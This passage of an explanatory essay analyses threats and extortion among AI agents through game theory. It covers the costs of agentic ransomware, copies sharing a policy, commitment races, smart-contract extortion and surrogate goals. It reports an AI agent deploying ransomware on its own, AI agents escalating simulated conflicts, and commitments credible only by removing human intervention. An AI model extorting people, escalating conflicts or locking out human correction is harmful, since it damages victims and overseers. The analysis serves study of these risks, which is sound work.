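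Mint's *New AI agent can hack systems and deploy ransomware without human help* quotes Sysdig's view that an attack costs close to nothing if the agent runs on stolen credentials. Under Galinkin's assumptions, including that 28 percent of victims pay, an attack that costs $4,200 makes a profit only if the average payment exceeds about $28,000. If the cost fell to $420, payments of about $2,800 would be enough. Cheaper attacks would therefore put at risk small businesses and households that are not worth attacking now.

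AI can also help a threatener choose how much to demand from each target. Suppose ten targets would pay up to $1,000 and ten others up to $5,000. A threatener who demands the same amount from everyone collects the most by demanding $5,000, which only the second group pays, for a total of $50,000. A threatener who can tell the groups apart collects $60,000 because all twenty targets pay.

However, cheap attacks may make victims less willing to pay. According to Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*, the JadePuffer agent locked 1,342 files with a random key and then discarded the key, so paying could not have recovered them. The bitcoin address in its ransom note often appears as an example in technical documents, so the money might have gone to a stranger. Like fake ransomware, careless agents would damage victims' trust that paying will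 recover their files, which reliable gangs depend on.

Automation could also help targets who are known to refuse. When only one target in a hundred refuses, recognising refusers saves Alice just $5 per encounter, but checking would still be worthwhile if an AI agent could look up a target's history for a few cents.

On balance, lower costs probably favour threateners, assuming that defence doesn't become cheaper at the same rate and that victims still expect to gain something by paying.

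### Copies that share a policy

Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI company can train a model once and run it as millions of separate agents. These agents may behave differently because their users give them different instructions. But if they respond to threats similarly, one agent's behavior is evidence about all the others. A million agents running on three models could then be more like three parties with very long records than a million strangers. Armstrong's grid, which is based on the number of threateners and targets, would have to use the number of policies instead.

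Shared policies could solve the free-rider problem among targets. When Alice could punish only one of twenty refusers, refusing was the better choice as long as enough others refused too. If the twenty targets are copies of one model that always make the same choice, none of them can end up refusing alone. Each copy loses $1,000 if they all pay and $500 on average if they all refuse, so they should refuse.

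The same applies when a refusal deters later threats. With 100 separate targets, each would have to deter 900 threats to benefit from refusing. If four models each decided for 25 targets, each model would have to deter only 36 threats for its users to break even as a group. A model that decided for all 100 would be in the same position as a large insurer and would have to deter only nine.

The comparison with an insurer depends on whether the model acts for its users as a group. Suppose Alice commits to punishing the first person on a published list who refuses to pay, and Bob is at the top. If Bob can give new instructions to his own copy of the model, he will tell it to pay, and the boycott will collapse one person at a time down the list, as before.

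Threateners can benefit from shared policies too. If twenty AI threateners are known to run on the same model, each one that carries out a threat makes the other nineteen more credible. Unlike Filipovich's two incumbents, they can't leave the fighting to each other, because if one did, they all would, and nobody would fight. But if one copy backs down in public, all twenty lose credibility.

Anyone who can run the same model as a target can test threats on it in private. Hammond and colleagues note that people can run the same code many times on different inputs before they deal with it. They present this as a way to build trust, but it could hurt a target that pays, because a threatener could find the largest demand that the model will meet, or even whether it pays 30 or 40 percent of the time. Being easy to copy helps a target that refuses, because tests would reveal its policy without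 anyone being harmed. They could let threateners recognise more than 90 percent of refusers, the point at which refusing becomes better than paying at Alice's prices.

These tests are informative only if the threatener has the right version of the model and knows roughly what its instructions are. A company could keep the instructions secret, but then it couldn't use the tests to prove that the model refuses.

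Some decision theorists think similarity between agents should change how they reason, as well as what others can learn about them. An agent playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near copy might cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues add that agents might avoid aggression for the same reason. The argument is weaker for threats, because the threatener and the target face different choices. Baumann suggests that even an agent that expects to make threats but never receive them might refrain if it followed the policy it would have wanted before knowing its role. Whether agents should reason this way is disputed.

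### Commitments that code can enforce

Software may be able to commit itself in ways that people can't, by letting others read its code or by handing control to a program that nobody can stop. This could help either side of a threat. Baumann found no clear winner between two agents that can read each other's code. He also describes an AI system that can predict people perfectly but that people can't understand. Some have argued that this helps the people, because the system will see any commitment they make, but they can't see its commitments. This argument assumes that people can bind themselves.

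Clifton warns of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and one can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. If both do so at the same moment, they crash. When drivers can see each other, one who sees that the other has no steering wheel knows to swerve, but each also has more reason to throw out their own.

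A larger population contains more pairs of threateners and targets that could clash. Suppose that each pair has a 1 percent chance of a clash, in which the threatener commits to punishing refusal and the target commits to refusing before either has seen the other's commitment. A single pair will probably avoid this, but twenty threateners and twenty targets form 400 pairs, of which an average of four will clash. If all the threateners run on one model and all the targets on another, the average could still be four, but there might be a 1 percent chance that all 400 pairs clash at once and otherwise none do.

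Commitments can also remove human oversight. Hammond and colleagues note that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to leave the decision to a machine. Mistakes are then harder to correct. If a million targets all paid and an automated system misread one payment in a thousand as a refusal, a thousand targets would still suffer the threatened harm.

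A program could also make a threatener's promises more believable. If a program was certain to release the decryption key once a victim paid, a ransomware gang could demand up to the full value of the files without first earning victims' trust. A program would help much less with promises to delete stolen data.

### Extortion by promising a reward

Binding promises may allow someone to extort a target they cannot hurt directly. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) show in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* how a promise to reward one person can threaten another.

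In a version of their example, Bob and his partner Carol each earn €10 when both make their usual choices. Carol has another option that would give her €8 and leave Bob with €6, so she normally has no reason to take it. An extortionist demands €2 from Bob and promises to give Carol €3 for choosing the other option if Bob refuses. She would then earn €11 by switching. Bob prefers to pay and keep €8.

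If Bob refuses, the extortionist has to give Carol €3 and gets nothing back, so the promise has the same credibility problem as Alice's button. Ramírez and colleagues therefore require the promise to be binding. They suggest that AI agents could make it binding with smart contracts, programs that automatically carry out an agreement on a shared digital ledger.

Bob may be able to answer with a promise of his own. If he offers Carol slightly more than €1 to stick with her usual choice, she does better by sticking with it, and he keeps almost €9. But the extortionist can prevent this by promising Carol more than €4 instead of €3. Bob would then have to offer her more than €2, so paying the extortionist would be cheaper. The larger promise costs the extortionist nothing extra as long as Bob pays.

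Ramírez and colleagues calculate that 56.25 percent of games with two players and two choices each allow this kind of extortion. This percentage counts possible ways to rank the outcomes, not real situations. The researchers say the analysis can extend to more players, but the promised reward may then have to depend on what several players do.

The scheme could greatly increase the number of potential threateners, because an extortionist would need only money and a way to make a binding promise, not Alice's button. Harming Bob must still be worthwhile for Carol, and she may refuse the reward if she expects to deal with him again.

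### Splitting into many agents

Baumann suggests that an AI system might be able to defend itself against threats by splitting into many agents, if they coordinate perfectly. A threatener would then have less to gain from threatening any one agent, but as much to lose if the others retaliated.

Suppose Bob splits his $10,000 equally between ten agents, and Alice threatens one of them with the loss of its $1,000 unless it pays her $100. If she carries out the threat, the other nine still have $9,000 with which to retaliate. If Bob had not split the money and she had carried out a threat against all of it, he would have had nothing left to retaliate with. If the nine agents were certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money, her threat would hardly be worth making for $100.

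Splitting can make things worse for Bob if the agents don't retaliate. Suppose all the stakes are a tenth of their former size, so pressing the button costs Alice $50 per agent, and each agent thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that she is committed. Bob would refuse her single demand if he were undivided. But Alice can threaten the ten agents in turn, and if the first refuses, she can press the button to make the others more likely to believe she is committed. By Kreps and Wilson's reasoning, the first eight agents would pay her a total of $800.

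The agents would be better off if each press still cost Alice $500. Each press would then have to secure five later payments of $100 to cover that cost, which is possible only near the start of a line of ten. Splitting therefore works best against threats that cost about as much to carry out against a small target as a large one. It works poorly against automated attacks, because an AI agent can attack a small target cheaply.

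Baumann has his own doubts about splitting up and thinks it might be better for separate agents to join together. The parts' threat to retaliate also has the usual credibility problem, although copies with a shared policy could probably overcome it more easily than people with separate interests.

Threateners could also split up. If Alice created an agent only to press the button after a refusal, that agent would bind her to her threat in the same way as her machine.

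### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, tested whether AI agents can learn to stop a hostile group. Their agents are sets of numerical rules, not language models, and the researchers improved them over 200 generations by keeping and varying the most successful. Ten players each start with a popularity of 100, which represents wealth and power. In each round, they can keep their tokens for defence, give them to other players to raise those players' popularity, or use them to steal popularity. Eight players were learning agents, and the other two were programmed to jointly attack the weakest remaining player.

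Some agents trained by playing with a random selection of other agents, some only with copies of themselves, and some with a mixture. Kretchmer and Crandall also gave some agents a way to send messages and some a form of fear. Fear by itself made no significant difference. The table shows the average final popularity of agents without fear, over 100 games in each condition.

| Training partners | Two attackers, no messages | Two attackers, with messages | No attackers, no messages |
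|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 81 | 85 | 123 |
| Half copies, half random | 136 | 153 | 240 |
| Only copies | 149 | 181 | 283 |

In every condition with attackers, the agents reduced between 93 and 99 percent of the attackers to almost nothing. The main difference was in how many tokens the agents kept for themselves while doing so. Without messages, agents trained with a random selection kept 81 percent of their tokens, while agents trained with copies kept 44 percent and gave most of the rest to each other.

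This supports the idea that shared policies help targets defend themselves. An agent that trains only with copies of itself does well only if its strategy works when everyone uses it, so it can't gain by leaving the defence to others. The final games used agents drawn from the 25 best strategies, which were not all identical, so the benefit did not depend on exact copying.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about extortion because the attackers make no demands and attack regardless of what the others do. Resistance can destroy them but can't persuade them to stop. The agents also had trouble with a danger they had not met in training. In some games with five players designed to imitate people, a few of those players became powerful and then eliminated the agents.

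Two experiments with language models looked at related problems, though neither was about extortion. Hammond and colleagues describe one by Piatti and colleagues (2024), who had groups of agents share resources such as a fishing lake. They tested 15 models, and even with the most advanced ones, the resource survived in only 54 percent of cases. In the other, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts, in some cases from a neutral start. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

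None of these three experiments varied the number of AI threateners and targets, so they can't show which arguments about large populations apply to AI systems. A direct test would vary the number of threateners, targets and different models they run on, and would let the agents see how earlier threats ended. It would also need to separate a model's default behavior from behavior it was instructed to produce.

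### Limiting the damage when commitments clash

If AI systems make incompatible commitments, they may still be able to agree to make the result less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, is working on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

One way for AI systems to avoid a costly conflict is to simulate it and accept the result. Suppose two systems each commit to demanding 60 percent of a resource worth $100. They are equally strong, and a fight would cost each of them $20, so each can expect $30 from fighting. If they accept the result of a simulated fight instead, each can expect $50. Neither has to lower its demand or agree on what would be fair.

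Another version is a surrogate goal, which Baumann proposed for threats. Bob could hand his decisions to an AI agent that minds losing a worthless digital picture slightly more than losing $10,000. If deleting the picture is slightly easier for Alice than pressing her button, she will threaten the picture instead. The agent is as likely to pay as before, but if it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, Bob loses only the picture.

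Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the picture, and Bob must not become a more attractive target. If the agent responded to anyone who could delete the picture, people who had no way of harming Bob before could now demand money from him. The agent would therefore have to respond only to people who could have made a real threat, which is harder when there are many potential threateners and Bob knows little about most of them.

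Another problem arises when other targets are watching. If they judge Alice by how much she is willing to lose, deleting the picture will impress them almost as much as pressing the button. But if they want to know whether she is willing to ruin someone, they will learn little from the deletion, and she may prefer to do the real harm. This matters most if Bob has a surrogate goal and the other nineteen targets do not.

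The Center on Long-Term Risk defines these improvements for any number of agents, although its worked examples have two. It says agents might not agree to an improvement even if all of them would benefit, because they may expect others to bargain harder once conflict is less harmful, or may each insist on a different improvement. It reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part, but one condition is that agents can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. With twenty parties, each would have to verify this for nineteen others, and any threatener that stayed out could still carry out its original threat.
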